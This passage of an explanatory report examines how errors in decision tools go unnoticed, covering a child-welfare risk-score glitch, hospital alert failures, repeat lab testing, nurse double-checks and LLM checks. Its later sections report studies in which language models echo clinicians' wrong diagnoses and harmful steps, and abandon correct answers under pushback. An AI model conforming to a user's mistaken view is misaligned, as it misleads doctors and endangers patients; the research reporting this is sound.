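It was less clear that screeners corrected overestimates. When the displayed score was too high, they chose to investigate about as often as when it was right, except in the highest band. Investigations followed 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of calls flagged by mistake.

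De-Arteaga and colleagues think an important reason for the good results is that screeners did not depend on the tool for their information. They had heard the call, and unlike the toddler's doctors, they could find correct data by opening the family's records, which included the reports that the tool had counted as zero. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that screeners received the score only after entering all the details of the call. A call took 25 to 35 minutes to handle, so most screeners had probably formed a view by then.

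Access to the records may also explain why screeners dealt better with scores that were too low. Such a score conflicts with something specific in the records, perhaps an earlier stay in foster care. When a score is too high, the records may simply contain nothing alarming, and a screener may reasonably suppose that the tool detected something they missed. Another reason, Cheng and Chouldechova suggest, is that staff would rather investigate unnecessarily than leave a child in danger.

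People in other jobs may show the opposite tendency. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland courts. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

### Did screeners correct the scores or mostly ignore them?

A screener who paid little attention to the tool would have produced much the same pattern. Families whose scores were too low often had worrying histories, and a screener who read those histories would have wanted an investigation whatever score the tool then showed.

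Some evidence supports this explanation. Fogliato and colleagues calculated the scores the tool would have given calls made before the county introduced it. Screeners had chosen an investigation more often for calls with higher calculated scores, with a correlation of 0.90. After the tool was introduced, the correlation was 0.98. Screeners in the earlier period had seen no scores, so they cannot have been correcting them.

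The displayed score also seems to have had only a modest influence. In Cheng and Chouldechova's data, among otherwise similar calls, each extra point was associated with a rise of about 0.8 percentage points in the chance that an experienced screener would choose an investigation. On that estimate, a score five points too low would reduce the chance by only about four percentage points.

But screeners did not ignore the tool altogether. Before it was introduced, they chose an investigation for 58% of the calls that would have deserved a flag. Afterwards they did so for 71%, and the rate was about the same whether or not the flag appeared. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that introducing the tool may have made screeners pay more attention to family history in the records. If so, the tool improved decisions partly by changing what people looked for, which helped even when the score was wrong.

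The comparison of 60% with 30% is hard to interpret because the glitch did not affect families at random: a false zero could erase a history only if the family had one. Fogliato and colleagues compared calls that should have had the same score, and found that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Perfect correction would have made the odds equal. The most likely explanation is that the affected families were at greater risk in ways that even the correct score did not capture. They were also more likely to receive services after an investigation.

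Cheng and Chouldechova's figures support the same conclusion. Among calls with the same displayed score, those whose score was an underestimate were 27 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those whose score was correct. Controlling for the month, the supervisor, the allegations and other features of the call reduced the difference to 12 points, less than half the original gap. Some of the remaining difference may still come from staff correcting for the faulty scores.

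The reanalysis is also less reassuring about false flags. The 2020 paper compared falsely flagged calls with flagged calls in general and found that fewer of them were investigated. In 2022, the researchers compared the 41 falsely flagged calls with similar calls that had no flag. The falsely flagged calls were investigated more often, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. This would fit with screeners deferring to the flag or being reluctant to ask a supervisor to overrule it. However, neither result met the paper's standard for statistical significance, and 41 calls are too few for a firm conclusion.

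A retrospective study can't show what screeners were thinking, because nobody recorded which files they opened or why they made each decision. It also can't show how many mistakes remained. Screeners closed about 40% of the underestimated calls in the 11-to-15 band, and without an investigation there is no record of whether those children needed help. The recalculated scores may also reflect some information added after the calls, because the records had changed by then. A randomised trial would avoid some of these problems, but it would mean deliberately showing staff false scores for children who might be in danger, which De-Arteaga and colleagues rightly regard as unethical.

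### Experience made little difference

Many of the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, so De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 76 screeners. Eleven had handled at least 300 calls both before and after the tool was introduced, 16 had started later and handled at least 300, and most of the other 49 were temporary staff.

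On calls without a flag, all three groups responded to underestimates almost identically. Compared with a correct score of the same value, an underestimate raised the chance of an investigation by about 14 percentage points among the experienced screeners, 15 among the newer ones and 14 among the temporary staff. The newer screeners followed the score slightly more closely in general. Their chance of investigating rose by about 1.1 percentage points for each extra point on the scale, compared with 0.8 for the experienced group.

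The result is encouraging for agencies with high staff turnover, but an office where nobody had ever made these decisions without a score might do worse. The newer screeners worked in an office where experienced colleagues still handled about 40% of the calls, and they had the same access to the records as those colleagues.

### Why good decisions did not expose the glitch

Even when screeners reached the right decision, they did not find the fault. Cheng and Chouldechova report that screeners did not know about the glitch, which lasted until 1 February 2019. A screener who ignored a score of 12 because the file showed three earlier reports may have protected that child, but the models could still receive the next family's history as a row of zeros, and a colleague might not open that family's file.

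The display showed screeners a score but none of the inputs, so they could not see when a family with three earlier reports was listed as having none. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have exposed the glitch, but might also have made things worse if screeners had trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

Screeners could also explain any odd score without suspecting faulty data, since the tool had no access to the call. Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, reasoned similarly about another risk score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of their discussions. The caseworkers tended to disregard scores in the middle of the range, and they attributed disagreements with the tool to its emphasis on the past and its lack of context. These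 explanations may often be right, but someone who expects wrong scores because the tool lacks context has little reason to suspect that a failed database query caused one.

A sensible division of work between people and a tool could have the same drawback. In *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised field experiment in child protection, workers with access to a tool shifted their discussions towards topics that complemented its inputs. The paper also reports less harm to children, so the arrangement probably worked well. But workers who leave the records to the tool may be less likely to notice when its records are wrong.

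An earlier fault in Allegheny County lasted for much less time. For the first four months, the tool displayed newborns' scores as 0, which is not on the 1-to-20 scale, and the county had fixed this by the end of November 2016. The later errors were much harder to spot because the wrong scores were still between 1 and 20.

How the county discovered the false zeros is unclear. Fogliato and colleagues write only that it did so some time after introducing the tool, and that neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the glitch. County officials later confirmed the wrong scores to reporters for Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), and said they had fixed the problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise the county for its openness, and say such faults are common but organisations seldom disclose them.

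An undiscovered fault can also mislead auditors. During the glitch, calls about Black children were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than calls about white children with the same displayed score. An auditor unaware of the glitch could have taken this as evidence that screeners were treating equal risks unequally. But Black children's scores were more often too low, and white children's more often too high. The difference almost disappeared when Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for whether each score was wrong and in which direction.

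### When hospital alerts failed

Hospital software provides a better record of how people discover recurring faults. Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four failures in the automatic alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston (*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, 2016). They estimated how many alerts were missing or extra by comparing the actual count with the number expected from normal periods.

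| Alert | What failed | Effect | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's code changed but the alert's rule did not | About 9,800 missing alerts | More than three years | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Somebody added two stray conditions to the rule | About 177,000 missing alerts | 850 days | Researchers' graphs, after the alert had resumed |
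| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade introduced a bug | About 859,000 extra alerts | A few days | Immediate reports from many users |
| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart patients | A drug classification service stopped recognising them | About 70,000 extra alerts | 19 days | Reports from users almost immediately |

One alert can appear several times for the same patient, so the number of patients affected was much smaller than these counts suggest.

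Clinicians quickly reported absurd alerts. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy included reminders to order mammograms and cervical smears. The antiplatelet fault was less absurd but still obvious, because the software recommended starting aspirin for patients who were already taking it. The input was clearly at fault, since the alert's rule was sound but the outside service had stopped listing any drugs in the antiplatelet group.

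The problem of missing alerts lasted far longer. The amiodarone alert reminded doctors to check the thyroid of anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year, because it can impair thyroid function. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still checked for 40. Existing patients kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients would not have needed an alert for a year. The number of alerts therefore declined slowly, as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug.

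Adam Wright, the study's lead author, came across the fault in February 2013 while showing the system to other researchers. He chose the amiodarone alert as an example, but it did not appear for several test patients. Staff fixed it the next day. Noticing the problem required only a reason to expect an alert at a particular moment, not special expertise.

That discovery prompted the team to graph all 201 active alerts. The alert for lead tests had abruptly become less frequent in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011, while similar alerts for other ages carried on normally. The team restored old backup tapes and found that someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status but left the required values blank. The software treated blank conditions as false, so the alert never appeared. Wright and colleagues suspect that an employee meant to edit a different rule.

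Someone had later removed the conditions, again without recording the change. This fixed the fault, but the hospital learned what had happened only because researchers investigated. Children who had missed a reminder in the meantime would not have benefited from the fix unless somebody knew to check on them.

Allegheny County's glitch resembled the missing alerts more than the absurd ones. It removed 1,958 flags and wrongly added 41, so most of the errors were missing flags. A screener could hardly report a missing flag without already knowing it should have been there.

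### Reports from users and patterns in the data

Users' reports do help uncover these malfunctions. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' information systems, and 27 said their organisation had experienced at least one. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, nine from ongoing testing and six from reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. The respondents were a small group of volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey gives only a rough idea of what happens elsewhere.

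A user's report of a problem also does not identify its cause. Users complained about the antiplatelet alert almost at once, but the hospital's teams needed several weeks to trace the fault to the classification service. Some complaints apparently did not reach the right people. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users at the hospital often knew about malfunctions while its software developers and safety leaders mostly did not.

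A larger study, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), analysed 68 malfunctions from 14 sites across the United States and included a search for faults that nobody had reported. The most common causes were mistakes in building a rule, mistakes in designing it, and new codes that nobody had added to it. At one medical centre, for example, an alert reminded doctors to check blood levels of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. When a new brand, Equetro, came out, staff added it to the list of drugs that doctors could order but not to the alert, so doctors got no reminder for patients on that brand.

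User reports were again the most common way malfunctions were discovered, partly because of how the researchers collected their cases. Most cases came from interviews and surveys, and people can describe only the malfunctions they know about. The researchers therefore also checked daily alert counts from four organisations, covering at least a year, for sudden jumps and drops. Some of these were deliberate, such as when staff switched off seasonal alerts, but several were caused by malfunctions that the organisations had not known about.

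At one site, the researchers found further faults by reading the reasons clinicians had typed when they overrode alerts. A single comment such as "already on aspirin" concerns one patient, but a hundred such comments about the same alert are evidence that its input or its rule is wrong. The Allegheny screeners' decisions contained similar evidence, but it was harder to use because a decision to investigate a low-scoring family might reflect something the caller had said.

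Newer work suggests that hospitals still have these problems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions, including false and missing alerts, that arose from the way software records how a patient takes a drug. In 2025, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* linked malfunctions, and the overrides they cause, to changes in clinical advice, working practices, software and hospital policy, and noted that similar faults recur across organisations. However, that paper is about finding faulty alerts in general, and no single case from 2025 or 2026 seems to be as well documented as those in Boston and Allegheny County.

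The county could probably have found the false zeros through monitoring, even if no screener suspected the tool. It could have tracked how many families appeared to have no history of earlier reports, for example. But if the queries had returned false zeros since the tool's first day, a graph of daily figures, like the one that revealed the problem with the lead alert, would have shown no sudden change. Staff would then have had to compare the live inputs with the older data used to build the models, or with the families' actual records.

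## What can running the tool again reveal?

Comparing a tool's inputs with the original records takes time, and staff do not always have access to both. Running the tool again is quicker, but what the second result can reveal depends on what changed between runs. Running it again can mean using the same data, retyping the data, repeating the measurements, changing one input on purpose, or using the same data after a software repair.

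### One wrong weight and five re-runs

Suppose a child weighs 44 pounds (20 kg), but a nurse records 44 kg, the same mistake that doubled the toddler's antibiotic. The software calculates the dose at 10 mg per kilogram, so it recommends 440 mg instead of 200 mg.

| Type of re-run | New dose | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Same data | 440 mg | Faults that come and go, such as a dropped connection |
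| Data typed in again | 200 mg if the typist notices the unit, otherwise 440 mg | Typing and copying errors |
| Data measured again | 200 mg if the new reading is in kilograms | Wrong or outdated readings |
| One input changed on purpose (44 kg to 22 kg) | 220 mg | Inputs that have no effect, or too much |
| Same data after a software repair | 440 mg | System errors that the repair removed |

Software like this always gives the same output for the same input, so it will recommend 440 mg however often the doctor runs it on the same record. A second run helps catch random faults. If a dropped connection spoils one run in 100, it will spoil both runs in only about one pair in 10,000. The wrong weight in the record affects every run, so a doctor who takes the second 440 mg as confirmation becomes more confident without good reason.

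Re-entering the weight helps only if the typist copies it from a more reliable source than the faulty record. If the nurse wrote "44 lb" on paper before typing 44 into a field meant for kilograms, a colleague working from the paper may notice the unit. Re-entry is better at catching typing slips, such as the 6 kg entered for the premature infant.

Weighing the child again is the most direct way to find the error. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority recommends weighing every patient and recording the weight in metric units, which would also keep a second nurse from misreading pounds as kilograms. But a second weighing on the same scale repeats any error in it, as happened with the emergency department's faulty scale.

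If the doctor halves the weight to 22 kg, the dose falls to 220 mg. The dose evidently depends on the weight, so the weight is worth checking, but the test can't show what the child weighs. If the dose stays at 440 mg, the doctor has found a system error, perhaps like the one at the Pennsylvania hospital where new weights did not reach the pharmacy's system. The doctor has to restore the original entry afterwards, or the test value may itself become a faulty input.

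Repairing the software would not change this child's dose because the software was not at fault. If the nurse had correctly recorded 20 kg and a bug had multiplied the weight by 2.2, the repair would lower the dose from 440 mg to 200 mg. The bug would explain the whole difference as long as the data had stayed the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues used a similar comparison to study the Allegheny glitch.

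### How child-welfare workers test their risk score

Allegheny County's call screeners and supervisors have changed inputs to learn how their tool behaves. Most knew little about what went into the score, partly because the county feared they would adjust the data to get the score they wanted. Researchers interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them at work. Some workers described running the tool without a family member, then running it again with that person included and comparing the two scores.

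Running the tool again with an input changed can help locate a faulty one. One screener described a high score that seemed to come mainly from mistakenly including a child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Removing him and running the tool again would show how much he had added to the score. The screener would still need to know about the father's situation to judge that he shouldn't have been included.

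Re-running the tool also corrected one screener's mistaken belief that allegations had no effect on the score. After telling the researchers this, the screener ran the tool on an existing case with newly added allegations of neglect and substance abuse, and saw the score rise. But workers could also draw the wrong conclusions from their experiments. Many concluded that more people in a report meant a higher score, which was broadly true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it.

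One supervisor saw the score change over several runs, even from 14 to 7, with no apparent change to the inputs. A statistical model of this kind normally gives the same score for the same data, so either an input had changed without the supervisor seeing it or something was faulty. The supervisor had no way to tell which. Experiences like this made some workers distrust the tool.

The workers could make only small changes because the tool read the saved case records, and larger changes would have damaged the documentation. Testing can also create a fault if someone keeps an altered entry because they prefer the result. According to *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024), earlier research found that caseworkers often adjust inputs to serve their needs. One worker in Allegheny County was sparing with allegation types that might unfairly raise a score.

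### Repeating critical blood tests

No study seems to have measured how often re-running a recommendation tool catches real faults. The closest evidence comes from hospital laboratories, many of which repeat a blood test when the result is critical, meaning it may signal a life-threatening emergency.

In *Utility and Necessity of Repeat Testing of Critical Values* (2013), Niu, Yan and colleagues examined 601 critical results for potassium, sodium, calcium and glucose at a Chinese hospital. The laboratory ran each sample a second time, and 24 results (4%) changed by more than the accepted margin of error. The rate was 2.1% for results within the range the analyser can measure reliably and 41.4% for the 29 results outside it.

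Eleven of the 12 large changes outside that range involved very high glucose, for which the laboratory had diluted the sample before the second run. These were therefore not exact repeats, and the dilution probably caused the changes. In 19 of the 24 cases with a large change, the second result was still in the critical range.

Deetz, Nolan and Scott (2012) found a similar rate in a much larger analysis, *An examination of the usefulness of repeat testing practices*. They examined 25,553 repeated results from 30 common tests and classed 668 of the first results (2.6%) as errors. Only 102 of these errors were within the analyser's range. Repeating a critical test delayed the report by a median of 5 to 17 minutes, depending on the test.

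How often a repeat counts as changing a result also depends on the margin allowed. In *Analytical robustness of nine common assays*, Neubig, Grotevendt and colleagues compared 237,261 pairs of measurements, each pair made on one sample by one machine. With a 5% margin, about 5 in 1,000 pairs disagreed for calcium and about 250 in 1,000 for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. A changed creatinine result may therefore reflect ordinary imprecision rather than a fault.

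These studies show that the analysers are precise, but a precise analyser can repeat the same error. *Critical value repeats* (Paxton, 2010) reports on a survey of 86 laboratories in which 79% ran repeat chemistry tests on the same analyser, although 91% had a backup. Peter Howanitz, one of the survey's authors, pointed out that a second analyser could expose a calibration error or an out-of-date reagent in the first.

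Repeating the test apparently exposed a real fault at two of the laboratories, where some platelet counts changed by a factor of ten. The suspected cause, according to the survey report, was that staff had not mixed the samples properly and the platelets were more evenly spread by the second count. But most laboratories did not look for the cause of a large discrepancy. For chemistry tests, 74% said they would run the sample a third time, which can settle which number to report without revealing why the first two differed.

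Repeating a test on the same tube will not show that the blood came from the wrong patient. *Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions* calls it "wrong blood in tube" when the label and the request form both name patient A but the tube contains patient B's blood. If the laboratory repeats a potassium test on that tube, the analyser correctly measures patient B's potassium both times, and the laboratory reports it as patient A's.

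Comparing the result with patient A's previous one has a better chance of exposing the mix-up. Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed this comparison, known as a delta check, in 1974 to find misidentified samples, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*. The Croatian guidelines in *Post-analytical laboratory work* explain that a delta check can also reveal contaminated or clotted samples. But it flags many patients whose condition has simply changed, and it can't show whether the old sample or the new one is wrong.

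*Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017) followed 4,505 testing episodes that delta checks had flagged at 49 laboratories. The laboratories recorded 234 problems with the testing, including 77 cases of interference, 62 of contamination, 51 of clotting and 12 of mislabelling, but only five errors in the analysis itself. Still, the typical laboratory retested in a quarter of episodes and never went back to the previous sample. More than 12 samples may well have been mislabelled, since the laboratories could count only those they found.

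### When the answer changes from run to run

Large language models generate text with some randomness, so they can give different answers to the same question. Running a request again can therefore reveal that an answer depends on a choice the user didn't know about. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, asked 20 people with no training in data analysis or chart design to explore data on films or cars with ChatGPT. Two of them got almost identical line charts of film budgets and takings, but with opposite trends, because one chart used each year's average and the other used its total. Each person saw only one version. If either had run the request again and got the other version, they would have had a reason to ask how ChatGPT had calculated the figures.

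Variation can also signal uncertainty. If ten runs produce ten different diagnoses, a doctor should put little weight on any one of them. Ten matching diagnoses are more reassuring, but every run uses the same model and the same case description. A gap in the model's training or a wrong test result in the description can therefore produce the same error every time.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models repeat bad suggestions. The researchers tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases and ran each case 20 times. In one condition, the prompt included a clinician's notes that lacked the right diagnosis and proposed next steps that could harm the patient. The table shows the average share of those harmful steps that appeared in the models' recommendations.

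| Worst likely harm | Appeared in at least one run | Appeared in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Keeping only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs would therefore remove many of the harmful ones, but it would also discard about a fifth of the helpful steps that an expert had suggested. The table somewhat overstates the benefit, because a doctor who asked only once would not see every harmful step that appeared across the 20 runs.

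This filter works well only against occasional errors. A harmful suggestion with a 30% chance of appearing in each run would pass about 2% of the time, but one with a 70% chance would pass about 95% of the time. The filter would have removed every potentially fatal step for ten of the 21 versions, but for two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, about 30% and 33% of such steps would have survived. A doctor might trust a step more after seeing it in most of 20 runs than after seeing it once.

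### When the second answer echoes the user

A doctor who disagrees with a language model may explain why and then ask again. The doctor's opinion is then part of the input, so the second run no longer uses the same data.

Lopez and colleagues measured the effect by giving the models each case alone and then again with an expert clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps. They told the models to do their own analysis. The share of answers that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% without the clinician's notes to 93.5% with them. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

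Some of this influence was useful. The expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, and the models included it an average of 20.4 percentage points more often after seeing the list. They may partly have been copying, and the same tendency did harm when the clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis. In those cases, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average than they had without any notes, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often. The Gemini 3 Pro versions were hardly affected, so newer models may be less prone to this.

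When a model changes its answer, the change can be just as hard to interpret. In another test, researchers argued for the correct diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when it had chosen correctly. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis every time, but it also switched away from a correct one 97% of the time, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. The GPT-5 versions with extended reasoning switched in 26% to 28% of cases when they were wrong and in 6% to 7% when they were right. A switch by one of these versions is some evidence that the new diagnosis is correct, but they would also keep a wrong diagnosis after most of a doctor's valid corrections.

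For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before sharing one's own. A doctor who has already given an opinion could start a new conversation and leave the opinion out. In the three models tested, saying "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered the accuracy lost to bad notes and kept the benefit of good ones. The researchers had prepared the notes and arguments in advance, so the size of these effects in ordinary conversations is uncertain.

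Asking a model to check its own work has a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues warn that a system evaluating its own output may repeat the reasoning that produced the error, so a consistent answer may still be wrong. In their study, ChatGPT produced 42 charts that the researchers judged unusable or hard to use, and it did not identify any of them as faulty. It suggested an improvement in 30 cases, but only as an option.

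Across 60 sessions, Lee and colleagues recorded only three attempts to verify the data. Participants mostly asked ChatGPT for its equations or for an explanation of how it had combined the figures. The answers could have revealed whether a chart used averages or totals, but they came from the system that had made the chart. Calculating a total separately from the original data would have been a stronger test. The participants were novices working on invented tasks, and people with more training or more at stake might check more often.

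## When does a second check count as independent?

Running the same tool again repeats most of its faults, so many organisations ask a second person or a different system to check. A check is independent if it does not rely on the data, method or conclusion of the work it checks. A second person or system may still rely on any of these.

A pharmacist who recalculated the toddler's 225 mg dose by hand from the recorded weight would have got the same answer, because both calculations used the same weight. If the weight had been right but the software had applied a bad dosing rule, a second doctor using the same software would have repeated the error. A nurse who asks a colleague "It's 225 mg, isn't it?" reveals the first answer, and the colleague may then look less hard for reasons to disagree.

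A check can be independent in one respect and not in another, so its value depends on which fault is present. The pharmacist's hand calculation could expose a bug in the software but not a wrong weight, whereas weighing the child again could expose only the wrong weight. A senior colleague in intensive care who gives a second opinion from the same chart forms a separate judgement, but the same false reading may mislead them.

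### Four per cent or ten

Suppose 1,000 prescriptions each contain an error, and each of two checkers misses 20% of errors. The first checker misses 200. If the second checker is no more likely to miss these errors than any others, they miss 20% of the 200, so both checkers miss 40 of the 1,000 errors, or 4%.

Now suppose the second checker misses half of the 200 errors the first missed, perhaps because both find the same errors hard to spot. Then 100 of the 1,000 errors, or 10%, get past both. The share that gets past both is the first checker's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second also misses. If the second misses all of them, 20% get through, the same as with no second check.

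To find out whether a second checker is independent of the first, both must be tested on the same errors. Suppose the first checker misses 200 of 1,000 errors. An independent second checker misses 40 of those 200 and 160 of the other 800, while a dependent one misses 100 of the 200 and 100 of the 800. Both second checkers have a miss rate of 20%, so testing each alone would not tell them apart.

The arithmetic also assumes that people work as carefully in a pair as they do alone. If each checker relied on the other and missed 45% of errors instead of 20%, about 20% would get past both even if their misses were independent, so the hospital would be paying two people to catch as many errors as one careful person. Either checker's objection also has to count, because a pair can do worse than one person if the second talks the first out of a correct doubt.

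### Two people in the cockpit

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. But in the follow-up to Skitka's experiment with students, adding a second crew member did not measurably change how often people followed wrong automated advice. Mosier's team later studied professional two-pilot crews in a simulator and found automation bias there too.

One likely reason is that both pilots see the same alert. If one of them reads a false fire message aloud, the other hears a conclusion before looking at the engine gauges. They could divide the work so that one handles the alert while the other reports the gauge readings without knowing what the alert said. This is hard to arrange in a cockpit because fire alerts are designed to get everyone's attention.

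### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have tested second checks far more than airlines have, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. In an independent double-check, each nurse separately verifies details like the drug, the dose and the patient. In a primed double-check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by naming the drug.

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) describes how her team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of the doses and set out in detail how to do one. Nurses did an independent double-check for only about 1% of those doses and a primed check for 93%.

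Double-checked doses had about 72 errors per 100, compared with 71 for doses that should have been double-checked but weren't. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the team found no link between double-checking and errors. The mandatory group included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checks work. The study is good evidence that the primed checks nurses did in practice did little to reduce errors.

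For other medicines, the policy let nurses decide whether to get a second check. Doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Nurses may ask for help when they have a specific doubt, which gives the second person something to look for. But because nurses chose which doses to check, the difference could have another cause.

The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies, only three of which reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Three of the 13 were of good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies looked at harm to patients.

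Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) ran the first direct test of independence, a randomised simulation reported in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. Forty-one pairs of nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines containing planted errors. Each pair did some sets with a single check and others with an enforced independent double-check. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double-checks caught 77.7%.

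The table compares these results with what we would expect if the two checks were independent. The third column is calculated by assuming that both members of a pair miss errors as often as nurses checking alone, and that their misses are unrelated.

| Nurses' experience | Missed by a single check | Predicted for an independent pair | Missed by a double-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 33.7% | 11.4% | 22.3% |
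| Under five years | 27.0% | 7.3% | 33.0% |
| Five years or more | 36.8% | 13.5% | 17.5% |

The experienced nurses came fairly close to the prediction. The early-career nurses missed slightly more errors with a double-check than with a single check, although that difference could easily be due to chance. They did better than the experienced nurses when checking alone.

Westbrook attributes the shortfall to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task that others share. Across the trial, nurses were about 10% less likely to detect an error in a pair than when checking alone. At that rate, the first nurse in a pair would have caught about 60% of the errors. The pair missed 22%, so the second nurse must have missed more than half of the errors the first missed.

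The effect was larger among early-career nurses, who detected 26% more errors alone than as the first checker in a pair. By the same rough calculation, the first nurse caught about 58% of the errors, and the second caught only about a fifth of those the first missed.

Loafing may not be the whole explanation. Some planted errors were presumably subtler than others, and both nurses are more likely to miss a subtle error even if they never speak to each other. A rule against sharing information can make the two checks independent in procedure, but the nurses' misses may still not be independent in the statistical sense used in the table.

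Enforcing independence also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines, and nurses overwhelmingly told the researchers it was not feasible on a busy ward. Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines. Leah Konwinski and colleagues found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths among 4,417 children there over 40 months. This is reassuring about common errors, but a study of that size could miss a rise in the very rare, lethal errors that are a main reason for double-checking high-risk medicines.

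ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* takes the opposite view. It cites a 2018 simulation by Douglass and colleagues in which 33% of nurse pairs caught a dosing error, compared with 9% of nurses doing a single check. Every pair caught a wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single checkers.

If one nurse catches 9% of dosing errors, two independent nurses should catch about 17%, but these pairs caught 33%. The most likely explanation is that the groups faced different tasks, since the double-check group gave insulin and the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative. The 33% also represents only seven pairs. In some pairs, when the first nurse raised a concern, the second falsely reassured them or hurried them along.

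Another result that ECRI cites may be more useful for catching faulty inputs. Second nurses using a checklist detected 80% of wrong-patient errors when the list prompted them to verify the patient's identity, and 15% when it did not. Even a fully independent check of the drug and dose can miss that both are meant for a different patient.

### Checking one model with others

Boredom and deference to senior colleagues don't affect software checks, but the software can share data and methods with the tool it checks. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning signal based on ratings from several language models. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers deliberately put clinically significant errors in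 three of the six recommendations, as in the earlier trial with GPT-4o.

Physicians in the treatment group saw a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. They also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models made by different companies. The control group saw only the recommendations.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points on average. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small or large. The trial can't show how much the traffic light contributed, because nobody received it without the reminder about ChatGPT's accuracy.

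According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the researchers planned to show red when the three models' average confidence rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it was above that level but below 100%, and green when all three ratings were 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the models rate a recommendation at 90%, 75% and 60%, the average is 75%, so the physician is shown red.

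Averaging can also hide a correct low rating. If two models rate a wrong recommendation at 100% and the third rates it at 60%, the average is about 87% and the light is orange. A physician who saw the three ratings separately might have asked why the third was lower.

The registration lists the raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had also produced the recommendations. This probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was not judging its own mistakes. In ordinary use it would be judging its own mistakes, and might rate a wrong answer highly for the same reason it gave that answer.

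All three models were also given the recommendation they were rating. Asking each for a diagnosis before showing it the recommendation, then comparing the answers, would remove that dependence, but the models would still rely on the same written case.

The diabetes screening system DIASENTINEL (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies even more heavily on shared data. It estimates a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year, then writes a report with recommendations from clinical guidelines. The language model that writes the report also judges whether the guidelines support the recommendations. Four other checks use fixed rules to compare the report with the risk score, the recorded test values, their trends over time and the guideline citations.

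The rule-based checks use a different method from the language model, so they can catch a number the model has made up. In a demonstration, the researchers altered a report to claim that a patient's blood glucose was rising. The system flagged the claim because the records showed a stable level, and displayed the claim and the records side by side.

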